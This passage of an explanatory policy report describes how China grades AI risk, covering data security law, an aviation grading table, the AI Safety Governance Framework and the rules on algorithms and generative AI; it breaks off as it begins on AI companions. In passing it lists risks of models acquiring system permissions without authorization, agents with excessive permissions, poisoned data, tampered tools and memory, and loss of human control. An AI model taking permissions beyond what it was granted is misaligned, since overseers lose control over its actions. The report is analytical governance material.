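# How China classifies and grades AI risk in policy, regulation and draft law

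## What classification and grading means and where it came from

Classification and grading (分类分级) is the method Chinese regulators use to decide how strictly to supervise something. They sort items by type, then rank them by importance or potential harm. Higher-ranked items carry stricter duties for whoever holds or runs them. China's legislature wrote the method into the Data Security Law of 2021, and Chinese policymakers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. It now appears throughout the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, and throughout draft AI laws that Chinese academics have proposed.

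The data rules came first, and regulators have had years to add harm tables, numerical thresholds and fines. These rules are the best example of how the method works in practice and where it stalls.

### The two steps

A pharmacy works in much the same way. The pharmacist first groups the stock by kind, such as painkillers or antibiotics. A separate decision determines whether each product goes on the open shelf, behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. A product's kind does not determine where it is kept, since aspirin and morphine are both painkillers but need different levels of control.

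Huld's *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data* explains that classification (分类) means sorting data by industry and business attributes, while grading (分级) means ranking it by risk and sensitivity. English translations of these terms vary. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, uses "categorized and graded", the legal database CYRILLA uses "classified and graded", and many English writers use "classification" for both steps.

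Sorting data by type determines which regulator is in charge. Under the national standard that Huld describes, a company first assigns its data to an industry, such as finance, energy, transport or healthcare, and then to a business line within it. Each industry has its own regulator, which may have its own grading rules.

### Article 21 of the Data Security Law

China's legislature passed the Data Security Law in June 2021, and it took effect that September. Article 21, in the English text of DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), contains two tests for grading data but no formula for combining them. The first is the importance of the data to economic and social development. The second is the danger to national security, public interests, or the lawful rights of individuals or organizations if someone alters, destroys, leaks or illegally obtains or uses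 the data.

Two grades, core data and important data, rank above ordinary data. Core data are those related to national security, the "lifelines" of the national economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. They fall under a "stricter management system" that the article does not describe. The statute does not define important data, which are in effect whatever official catalogues list. A national coordination mechanism guides the ministries in drawing up these catalogues, and each region and department must set a specific catalogue for its own area or industry.

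Anyone who handles data listed as important must name a responsible person and a management body, assess the risks periodically, and send the regulator a report covering the types and amounts of data involved. A company that neglects its data security duties faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, rising to 2 million if it refuses to correct the problem or causes a serious leak, and it can lose its licence. The fine for unlawfully sending important data abroad can reach 10 million yuan in serious cases. The same maximum applies to breaches of the core data rules that endanger national sovereignty, security or development interests, with criminal liability as well if the breach is a crime.

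The scale does not cover all sensitive data. State secrets have their own law, and the Data Security Law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission. A popular illustration of the scale comes from Qin An, the head of a Beijing cyberspace institute. When regulators published draft rules in November 2021, he told Global Times that data on military aircraft or airports are core data, data on cargo transport at civil airports are important data, and information on general flights is general data (*China mulls hierarchical data classification management and protection system*, 2021). However, his example of core data falls largely under the separate military rules.

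### Flight data through the grades

In July 2025 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (中国民用航空局) issued *民航领域数据分类分级要求*, a sector standard on classifying and grading flight and passenger data. It adapts the 2024 national standard to airlines, airports and air traffic control.

An airline begins by sorting its data into nine domains, including safety supervision, market management, air traffic management and airport engineering. Ticket bookings go under market management, and runway data goes under airport engineering. The airline also separates personal information, because other laws apply to that information.

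The airline then grades the data. It first notes the features that affect potential harm: which groups and regions the data describe, how important and precise they are, how many people or aircraft they cover, and how much they reveal once processed. It then estimates how much a leak, tampering, destruction or illegal use would harm each of six kinds of interest, using four degrees of harm, and uses a table to convert these estimates into a grade.

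| Interest harmed | Serious harm | Moderate harm | Slight harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important | General |
| Economic operation | Core | Important | General | General |
| Social order | Core | Important | General | General |
| Public interest | Core | Important | General | General |
| Rights of organizations | General | General | General | General |
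| Rights of individuals | General | General | General | General |

If the rows give different grades, the highest one applies. The national standard, *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (2024), sets the same rule in Code of China's English text.

Article 21 counts the rights of individuals and organizations among the interests at stake, but the bottom two rows of the aviation table show that harm to a company or a private person never raises data above the general grade, however severe it is. This applies even to bankruptcy, which the standard includes in its description of serious harm to an organization. The upper two grades protect the state, the economy and the public at large.

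The grade given to passenger records depends on how many people they cover. If a small airline holds the details of 300,000 travellers, a leak would hurt those travellers, but the records would ordinarily remain general data. Passenger information becomes important data above 1 million people and core data above 100 million. The regulator treats harm to enough individuals as harm to the public. Flight recorder and cockpit voice recorder data from an accident are important data regardless of how many people are involved, because the standard names them explicitly.

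The grade given to data can also change. Passenger details, flight information and travel records may each be unremarkable, but an airline that combines them can reconstruct a person's movements, so the combined set goes up a grade. The grade of a flight plan can go down once the flight is over, and so can the grade of revenue figures that the industry has already published. Precise position data go up a grade when they reach an accuracy threshold set by the regulator, but the standard's example leaves the figure blank, giving the permitted error as "XX" metres.

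Airlines and airports grade their own data first. They submit a catalogue of their important data but may only make suggestions about core data. Under the regulator's trial rules on data management, 民航局's *民航数据管理办法（试行）* (2025), the regulator itself draws up the sector's catalogues of important and core data and sets the security requirements for each grade. National authorities can also classify data as important or core on their own assessment. Gong and Luo's *China's Data and Privacy Regime for the Civil Aviation Sector*, written while the rules were still in draft, considered this bottom-up approach the more pragmatic one, since the regulator can build its catalogue from what companies report. Under this approach, companies start grading before they know the final list.

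### The protection scheme for information systems

The method also has an older origin in cybersecurity. The Multi-Level Protection System ranks networks and information systems by numbered levels, with stricter security at higher levels. The Data Security Law instead grades the data those systems carry. Article 27 of that law links the two by requiring anyone who handles data over the internet to meet the law's security duties on the basis of the protection system.

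The draft rules of November 2021 would have tied the two rankings together more tightly. Under Article 9 in DigiChina's *Online Data Security Management Regulations (Draft for Comment)* (2021), a system that handles important data would in principle have to meet level three of the scheme or higher. Health regulators' 2022 cybersecurity measures use the same cut-off, giving priority to networks at level three and above, according to a guide to important health data, *健康医疗信息 重要数据识别和管理指南* (2024). Aviation companies enter both rankings on one form, with the grade of each set of data in one column and the protection level of the system that holds it in another.

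This older scheme is in one respect the closer precedent for AI. A chatbot or a medical diagnosis tool is a working system that people depend on, so a regulator grading it has to consider what it does and what happens when it fails, as well as how sensitive its data is.

### How long important data stayed undefined

A statute that sets the grades but leaves catalogues to define what falls in each is only as clear as those catalogues, and China's were slow to arrive. The term "important data" entered Chinese law with the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, according to TechHQ's *China's data law*. Companies had to back up and encrypt such data without an official list of what counted as important.

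Regulators tried several times to define "important data", including in draft measures of May 2019, which are available in English in New America's *China's New Draft 'Data Security Management Measures'* (2019). In 2021 the industry ministry proposed that information likely to threaten a long list of national interests, including AI security, would count as important, and that information posing a "serious threat" to the same interests would count as core, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to block ‘core’ industrial, telecoms data from leaving the country*. The November 2021 draft had a longer list of examples but ended with a catch-all for other data that might affect security in fields from politics and culture to outer space and the deep sea, according to WilmerHale's *China Publishes Draft Regulations on the Administration of Network Data Security* (2021).

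Meanwhile, the standards committee was working on a separate guideline for identifying important data. Work began in April 2021, and three drafts came out between January and May 2022, according to *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024), by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC. The law firm Linklaters, in *China*, also lists a consultation draft from September 2022 and a version that leaked in March 2023. The guideline eventually became an annex to the national standard on data classification and grading, GB/T 43697-2024, rather than a standard of its own. The authorities released that standard on 15 March 2024, and it took effect in October 2024.

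Nearly seven years after the term "important data" entered the law, Huld wrote that no government regulation or standard had clearly defined it, although companies needed a security assessment to send such data abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and AI, had just eased the problem with a default rule for exports, under which data do not count as important unless a regulator has explicitly identified them as such. Companies therefore benefit from any gap in the catalogues until it is filled.

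Even the 2024 standard mostly gives factors to weigh rather than a list of items to look up. These factors include whether the data could help another country launch a military attack and whether they directly affect the order of the market economy. Sector rules still lag behind the standard, and some use a different number of grades. Guidance for the financial industry has four because it splits general data into "sensitive" and "ordinary", as Linklaters reports in *China new guidance on classifying data and identifying important data*.

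Local governments have filled some of the gaps by publishing lists of data that need official clearance before export. These are called negative lists because data outside them can generally leave freely. Tianjin's free trade zone published the first in May 2024, according to Huld's *Tianjin Free Trade Zone Releases China’s First Negative List*. Beijing's list now covers nine sectors and 612 data fields, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing*. The city's rules for compiling it, 北京市人民政府's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, give priority to sector regulators' grading standards, including those circulated only within an industry. Local reference rules apply where a sector has no standard. Core data are excluded from the list and are subject to stricter controls.

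One of the nine sectors is AI training data. The first entry under important data in the list, 北京市人民政府's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*, is fairly concrete. It covers high-value data that affect the industry's competitiveness, such as algorithm source code, control programs and base-model data. The second covers audio, images and text whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. This repeats the general definition of important data almost word for word, so it doesn't help a company work out whether its training data are important.

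### The institutions and the force of their documents

Several bodies take part in this work, and their documents differ in legal force. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass statutes. The State Council, the cabinet, issues administrative regulations. Below it, ministries and agencies write departmental rules for their own fields. Under the Data Security Law, the CAC coordinates network data security, while ministries for industry, finance, transport, health and other sectors supervise their own industries.

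Technical standards come from different bodies. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drafts standards on data and AI security, and the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issue the national ones.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, with the heaviest penalties |
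| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, subordinate to statutes |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Binding, within limits that statutes and regulations set |
| National standard | TC260 and other technical committees | Binding if mandatory; voluntary if recommended |
| Policy framework | TC260 | None |
| Scholars' draft law | Academics | None |

Under the *民用航空行政处罚实施办法* (2024), a Ministry of Transport (交通运输部) rule on aviation penalties, departmental rules must keep to the offences, types of penalty and ranges already set by statutes and administrative regulations. Where no such law exists, a ministry may create only lighter penalties, such as a warning or a public reprimand. An agency that wanted to enforce a new AI tier with heavy fines would therefore need the legislature or the State Council to act first.

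The "T" in GB/T 43697-2024 marks it as a recommended standard, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But regulators can give a recommended text force by referring to it. The 2025 trial rules require aviation companies to grade their data by the sector's method, and the regulator can order a company that breaches its security requirements to fix the breach by a deadline. Beijing's export list likewise requires AI companies to process training data in line with a technical document on the safety of generative AI services.

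Drafts for public comment are not legally binding. The State Council eventually passed a version of the 2021 data rules, which requires companies to match the security of their systems to the grade of the data they handle, according to China Briefing's *China's State Council Passes Key Data Security Regulations*. A scholars' draft is further from becoming law because no state body has proposed it. The best-known example for AI, the 2024 draft from a group led by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, would create a specially regulated tier of "critical AI", but developers of such models have no obligations under it today.

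## How the AI Safety Governance Framework grades risk

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing China has to a general grading scheme for AI. TC260 published the first version in September 2024, the second in September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week. The CAC guided work on the third version, and research institutes and companies took part, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

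The Framework sorts AI risks into three categories. It then grades them by the setting in which people use a system, how capable it is and how widely people use it. The grading principle contains no number or formula. TC260 has since drafted a national standard with a fuller procedure and expects sector regulators to work out the details.

### Three families of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) separates risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application and derivative risks to society.

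Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. A model may "hallucinate", or produce false statements that look plausible. Its training data may have unclear origins, or an attacker may have poisoned them. TC260 also includes supply chain risks that have little to do with engineering, such as export controls by other countries that cut off access to chips and software.

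Application risks arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, or when a system fails at its task. Version 3.0 first lists risks from AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and then risks from embodied AI, such as robots that work in factories or operating theatres. A third group covers AI's effect on cybersecurity, including how easily an unskilled attacker can now launch a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language.

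Derivative risks are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) gives examples from version 2.0: weaker demand for labour, heavy use of electricity, land and water by computing centres, and emotional dependence on humanlike products. The framework also classes the loss of human control over AI as a derivative risk.

A risk's family does not determine its grade. A hallucination is an inherent risk whether it gives a shopper the wrong opening hours or a nurse the wrong dose. Some problems also fit in two families. Version 3.0 lists models that acquire system permissions without authorization under inherent risks, and agents with excessive permissions under application risks. A company could face both from one badly configured agent.

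Derivative risks are hard to grade. A fall in demand for office workers, for example, would come from thousands of applications together, each of which might deserve a low grade on its own.

### The criteria and the levels

The grading rule is a single clause in principle 1.2 of version 3.0. An assessor should consider the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application, and then match countermeasures to the risk grade. The Chinese list of factors ends with 等, which here means "and so on", so the assessor may add others.

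The table below gives the ordinary meaning of each criterion. Its descriptions of scenario and intelligence follow China Briefing's descriptions of similar terms in TC260's draft standard.

| Criterion | What it covers | What an assessor still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | The setting and sector, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services | Whether every use in a sensitive sector is sensitive, including routine office work |
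| Level of intelligence | How capable and autonomous the system is | Whether to go by test results or by what the operator lets the system do |
| Scale of application | How widely people use the system | Whether to count users, installations or everyone a failure would affect |

Principle 1.2 doesn't weight the criteria or set cut-offs for them. Under the data rules, an airline's passenger information becomes important data when it covers more than 1 million people, but a chatbot developer has no equivalent figure for users and no score that separates one level of intelligence from the next.

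Version 2.0 of the framework has five levels of risk. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, translates them as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Its account mentions no thresholds between the levels. Sheehan and Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the scheme as relatively high-level and "a bit bureaucratic" in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They noted that the drafters want sector regulators to adapt it to their own fields.

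The framework also links grades to consequences only loosely. The chapter on technical countermeasures in version 3.0 is organized by the three risk families, and the safety guidelines are organized by the stages of a system's life, from research and development to everyday use. A developer who finds a risk to be "major" can look up measures for that type of risk, but the chapter headings do not separate measures for major risks from those for moderate ones.

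### The draft national standard

TC260 has begun turning the criteria into a grading procedure. Ten days after it released version 2.0, it invited organizations to help write a formal grading standard, Sheehan and Singer report. The committee's secretariat released the draft standard, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, for public comment on 15 July 2026, according to Mok (2026). Developers and operators of AI applications would use it to grade their own products.

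According to China Briefing, the company first describes the application by recording the scenario, the task (such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control) and how intelligent the system is. This description helps the company identify which risks apply. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

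The company then grades each risk by how likely it is to occur and how severe its effects would be, using five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. If the assessment produces different levels, the whole application gets the highest one. The national standard on data grading has the same rule.

The draft differs from the Framework in ways that could change the result of an assessment. The Framework uses scenario and intelligence to grade risks, while the draft uses them to identify risks and grades those risks by probability and severity. The draft also adds the type of task to the named attributes and drops scale, although an assessor could still count scale under severity, since a failure that reaches more people usually does more harm. The draft's five domains do not match the Framework's three families, so a company that has sorted its risks under the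 Framework would have to sort them again.

Grading by probability and severity improves on a bare list of criteria because it shows why each criterion matters. A hospital setting matters, for example, because mistakes there can injure people. But probability and severity are both estimates, so two companies with the same product can follow every step correctly and still get different grades if one is more optimistic about how often its product will fail.

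The strictest-level rule prevents a company from offsetting one dangerous function with many harmless ones. It also gives the company a reason to split a product into separate applications, so that the dangerous function does not raise the grade of the rest. The grades would then depend largely on what counts as a single application.

Both China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments, which would make the consultation 14 months long. The year may be a mistake, because the same day in 2026 would make it exactly 60 days. The text is a draft in either case.

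A final version would probably be a recommended standard, but China Briefing expects it to matter because regulators often use such standards as a benchmark when checking compliance with binding laws. State-owned enterprises may also ask for conformity in their tenders before any law requires it. China Briefing advises companies to design products and human oversight around a target grade, because lowering the grade of a live product would cost far more.

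### Grading a customer-service chatbot

Suppose an online retailer runs a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns. The bot can look up an order but cannot change it.

Most of the criteria point to a low grade. Retail is a less sensitive setting than medicine or finance, and a wrong delivery date does little harm. The system's task is to generate content, and it has little autonomy because a customer or an employee has to act on what it writes.

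The bot's scale, however, supports a higher grade. If it handles 10 million conversations a month and gets one in a thousand wrong, it misinforms 10,000 customers a month. Principle 1.2 has no rule for weighing a large audience against small stakes, so one assessor could grade the bot as low risk because each mistake is trivial, while another could grade it as moderate because there are so many mistakes.

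Under the draft standard, this problem shifts to the severity rating. Errors at that volume are practically certain, so the assessor would rate their probability as high. But the severity rating would depend on whether the assessor considers the harm to one customer or the total harm to all 10,000.

Changes in how the bot is used would make the case harder to grade, even if the retailer kept the same underlying model. The retailer might let the bot issue refunds, which would make it an agent with access to money, or license it to a bank, which would move it into finance. Customers might start typing in identity numbers or health complaints, and the bot would hold sensitive personal information. The retailer would have to decide which of these changes require a new assessment and how much each one affects the grade.

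### Grading an agent in a power grid

Suppose a regional grid operator uses an agent to balance supply and demand. The agent reads sensor data, forecasts consumption and sends switching commands to substations.

The scenario is sensitive because a blackout can stop trains and endanger hospital patients. The agent ranks high on intelligence because it has autonomous control, plans several steps ahead and uses other software.

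Scale is less clear. Perhaps a dozen engineers use the agent, in one control room. That is far fewer people than use the retailer's chatbot, but a failure could leave millions without electricity. Principle 1.2 refers only to the "scale" of application, so an assessor has to decide whether to count users or the people affected. Counting the people affected makes more sense if the purpose is to prevent harm.

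Version 3.0 divides the risks of agents into four groups, and each could lead to a blackout here:

- **Identity and permissions:** the operator gives the agent access to more substations than it needs, and an attacker steals its credentials.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands an instruction to reduce load and disconnects the wrong district.
- **Tools and execution:** someone tampers with the weather service that the agent uses for its forecasts.
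- **Memory:** false sensor readings stay in the agent's long-term memory and distort later decisions.

Severity would plausibly put the agent in one of the top two levels. Probability is harder to estimate because a grid operator has no long record of failures by AI agents. It would have to rely on simulations and the opinions of its engineers. Whether an unlikely but disastrous blackout is "major" or "extraordinarily major" then depends largely on how unlikely those engineers believe it is.

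The operator could try to lower the grade by requiring an engineer to approve every switching command, which formally changes the task from autonomous control to decision support. The approval step helps if the engineer has time to check each command. In an emergency with only seconds to act, the engineer might approve everything, leaving the agent effectively in control. The assessor has to judge how the control room works in practice, which the written procedure may not show.

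Most assessors would put the retailer's chatbot near the bottom of the scale and the unsupervised grid agent near the top. They would disagree more about a bank's chatbot that issues refunds, or a grid agent supervised by an engineer. If regulators later attach duties to the upper levels, disputes over grades will come mostly from the owners of applications in the middle.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

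The idea of grading AI predates the Framework. In October 2023 the CAC published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels and for management by type and grade. But *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* (2024), a Chinese article, found that the idea was still taking shape and had no concrete rules yet. It recommended a dedicated AI law that would borrow from the EU's.

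TC260 took a softer route. The Framework has changed with each version:

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk families | Inherent and application | Inherent, application and derivative | Inherent, application and derivative |
| Grading | The general idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk and three criteria | The same three criteria, with an appendix of grading principles |
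| Safety guidelines | Arranged by who is responsible | Arranged by stage of the system's life | Arranged by stage of the system's life |
| Notable additions | | Principles for trustworthy AI | A risk management framework for agents |

Sources disagree on whether version 1.0 had a separate family for derivative risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes three families in that version, including derivative risks, but SESEC and Jiang both date the derivative family to version 2.0. TC260's January 2025 draft plan for AI safety standards, which was based on version 1.0, supports the later date. SESEC reports that the plan covers three types of inherent risk and four types of application risk. Some of the social concerns already appeared in 2024 under other headings. Sheehan and Singer quote a vague passage in version 1.0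 about changing views on employment, fertility and education.

Version 2.0 also changed what the grades apply to. SESEC notes that the first version contained only the concept of grading AI systems, while the second grades risks. One system can carry dozens of risks at different levels, so a regulator that wants to supervise systems needs a way to combine those levels into a single grade, which the strictest-level rule in the draft standard provides.

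The CAC's announcement of version 2.0, which Geopolitechs reproduces in English, describes the work on the new method only as "exploring risk grading methods". The 新华网 notice for version 3.0 mentions updated risk categories, technical countermeasures and governance measures, but not changes in grading.

The biggest change in version 3.0 concerns agents. The preface describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that performs tasks, and the spread of risks from cyberspace into the physical world. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the attention to agents and embodied AI a structural shift in governance. Wen added that regulators may use the Framework as a benchmark although it is not mandatory.

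### Separate standards for agents

Appendix 2 of version 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents. It takes up nine pages in Chinese, compared with three for the appendix on grading principles.

TC260 had already published a 90-page report on agent safety in spring 2026. The report identifies 11 threats across perception, planning, memory and action, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the safety organization Concordia AI. TC260 proposed eight new standards in the report and prioritized six of them for the next one to two years. One of the six would classify the security of agent applications.

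If TC260 completes that standard as well as the general one, the grid operator might have to grade its agent under both, and the drafters would need to decide which grade prevails when they differ. A separate scale could still be worthwhile, because permissions matter much more for agents than for other software. The same agent is far more dangerous when it can send commands to a substation than when it can only read the sensors.

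A binding text on agents may arrive sooner. China's national standards administration has ordered work on a mandatory standard with basic security requirements for agent applications (国家标准委, 2026). TC260's working group on AI safety discussed the standard's progress on 18 July at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 新浪网's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). Basic requirements don't need grades, so regulators could impose the same minimum on every agent and postpone the debate about levels.

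### Scales that do not match

Other Chinese bodies have published their own scales in the meantime. In July 2026 the industry ministry approved a standard on AI risk management, YD/T 7173-2026, effective 1 November. 宋 (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, reports that the standard has four grades of risk: severe, high, medium and low. A risk is low if it would cause a small financial loss or limited damage to an organization's reputation, and severe if it would halt the organization's key business, leak its critical data, or seriously damage its property or reputation.

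These examples are more concrete than anything in principle 1.2, but they concern a different kind of harm. Harm to a single company is enough for the highest grade here, whereas under the aviation data rules it never rates above the lowest. A small retailer could therefore record a faulty chatbot that ruins its business as a severe risk, while a regulator concerned with the public could grade the same risk as minor.

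In June 2026, the state news site Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, released a guide that grades assistant agents from L1 to L5 by how well they are protected. An L1 agent has basic safeguards, and an L5 agent can withstand advanced and persistent attacks, according to 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026). The Framework also has five levels, but its level five is the worst grade, while the guide's is the best. The two could be used together, by requiring better-protected agents for riskier uses.

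In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues (2026) found the existing ways of classifying and grading language-model risks fragmented and disconnected. They proposed grading risks as high, medium or low using a modified version of DREAD. This software-security method rates a flaw by the damage it can cause, how easily an attacker can reproduce and exploit it, how many users it affects and how easily someone can discover it.

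| Scale | What it ranks | Levels | Meaning of the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, version 2.0 | AI risks | 5 | Extremely serious risk |
| TC260's draft standard | AI applications | 5 | Extraordinarily major risk |
| YD/T 7173-2026 | Risks in AI systems | 4 | Severe risk |
| Xinhuanet guide | Protection of assistant agents | 5 | Strongest protection |
| Jia and colleagues | Language-model risks | 3 | High risk |

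Risk can be graded with a numerical score, but setting the boundaries still requires judgement. Someone has to decide how many affected users warrant a high score and what total counts as high risk. A scoring method lets everyone see those decisions and apply them in the same way.

### Whether sector regulators should set the boundaries

The case for letting sector regulators set the boundaries is that they know the consequences of failure in their fields. A health regulator understands what happens when a diagnosis is wrong, and a financial regulator knows which systems would cause a panic if they failed. A single national threshold would be too strict for some fields and too lax for others. It would also quickly become outdated, given how much AI agents changed between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework.

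Sector regulators can set boundaries that companies can easily apply. The securities industry's table for grading information systems, *网络和信息系统分类表*, is an example, though it does not cover AI. It starts with a general matrix of harm to investors, social order and national financial security, then adds numerical thresholds. A brokerage's real-time trading system is in class four if it averages more than 1 million active users a day over 20 trading days, and in class three if it averages between 100,000 and 1 million. An exchange's main trading system is in class five however many users it has.

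Data centres of the health, education and emergency management authorities, along with two of the largest state banks, have already helped to write TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a general guide to the security of AI applications. In June 2026 TC260 published draft guides for healthcare and education. The healthcare draft keeps physicians as the decision-makers in medical practice, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). This helps hospitals because it rules out autonomous diagnosis whatever the software's grade.

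In July the working group moved guidance documents for six sectors towards public comment, according to 新浪网: broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. None of them covers energy, so they would not help the operator of the grid agent, even though that agent probably deserves one of the highest grades in the country.

The objection to this arrangement is that people interpret grades differently when the boundaries between them are undefined. A company grades its own application first and has an incentive to grade it low. An official who suspects that the grade is too low has no numerical threshold to cite. Companies that grade honestly could then have more work than competitors that understate their risk.

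Delay makes this problem worse. Ten months after version 2.0 was released, Guo Xiujing and Feng Hongrong (2026) wrote in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系* that schools still lacked standards and that supervision had gaps. They called for different risk thresholds and entry requirements for different uses of AI in education. The history of important data suggests that such gaps can last for years.

General-purpose assistants are also hard to grade because they don belong to any one sector. The same agent on a phone may book a train, move money between accounts and answer a question about medication. If the strictest grade applies, the agent must meet the requirements of the most sensitive field it touches, and almost every capable assistant ends up near the top of the scale. If the developer may choose a single main use instead, it will choose a low-risk one, such as travel planning.

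Sector regulators should therefore set many of the boundaries, but they need a common starting point, which the Framework does not yet give them. China's data rules divide the work better, because the national standard provides a shared method and the aviation regulator sets its own figures. TC260 could provide a similar starting point for AI by publishing a shared table of harms, stating whether scale means the number of users or the number of people affected, and setting default thresholds for applications that no sector regulator has covered.

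## The tiers that already bind companies

Companies that run AI services in China already have legal duties under separate rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI, AI companions and research ethics. None of these rules uses the Framework's levels of risk. Three of the four call for classification and grading, but they don't set out a scale of grades. A company has to check whether its service meets a condition that adds duties, such as the ability to influence public opinion. If it does, the company must usually give the regulator an assessment, a filing or both.

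### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC and three other agencies issued the first of these rules at the end of 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalize recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. This includes short-video feeds, search engines and systems that assign orders to delivery riders.

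Article 23 in DigiChina's translation of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) instructs regulators to set up a graded system for managing providers of algorithmic recommendation services. Regulators should consider whether a service can sway public opinion or mobilize people, what kind of content it carries, how many users it has, how important its data are and how far it interferes in what users do. The article sets no levels or cut-offs, so the operator of a video platform with 5 million users cannot tell from it whether that number counts as large.

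Only the first of these factors triggers a duty elsewhere in the rules. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. It must file within 10 working days of starting the service and include the algorithm's type, its field of application and a self-assessment report. If the papers are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app. The provider must also update the filing within 10 working days of any change.

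Providers without this kind of influence have only the basic duties. They must check their algorithms regularly, explain to users in general terms how the recommendations work, and let users switch the recommendations off.

The rules do not define the phrase that separates the two groups. A microblog's list of trending topics clearly belongs in the upper group. A recipe app is harder to place, because its rankings affect little beyond what people cook, but users may post comments under the recipes. The condition covers political and social influence but not physical danger, so an algorithm that sets impossible delivery times does not need a filing just because it can cause road accidents. A separate article on workers' rights covers such systems regardless of their influence.

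The penalties are modest. Regulators first warn a provider that fails to file and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is one-hundredth of that for unlawfully exporting important data. The rules set no fine of their own for a missing security assessment and refer regulators to other laws.

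### Generative AI services

The CAC and six other agencies issued measures on generative AI in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a company that develops a model or uses one internally without offering it to the public, however capable the model is.

Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the English text held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the basic duties of a provider whose service is open to the public include using lawful sources of training data, making service agreements with users, labeling generated images and video, and providing a channel for complaints. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and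 report to the regulator. These duties also apply to companies that offer a model through a programming interface.

The upper tier has the same condition as the algorithm rules. Article 17 requires providers whose services have public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

The April 2023 draft required a security assessment before any generative AI service could open to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final text limits this requirement to services with influence over public opinion. The change probably exempts narrow tools, such as one that removes the background from product photos. It helps general chatbots less, since one that answers questions about news and history can plausibly influence opinion.

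The measures mention grading twice. Article 3 calls for "tolerant and cautious" management by category and grade, and Article 16 calls for the competent departments to write rules or guidelines for their own fields. The measures do not define any grades. A provider that breaks the measures faces penalties under existing laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service, but the measures do not provide for fines.

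Technical standards supply some of the missing detail. GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard, contains basic safety requirements for generative AI services, including procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models so quickly. TC260's draft general guide to AI applications also distinguishes services by their influence over opinion. It advises providers of services that can spread opinion to employ enough human monitors for the scale of the service, but doesn't specify a ratio of monitors to users.

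### AI companions and the number of users

The rules on AI companions are the first of these instruments to express user scale as a number. Five agencies led by the CAC issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*).

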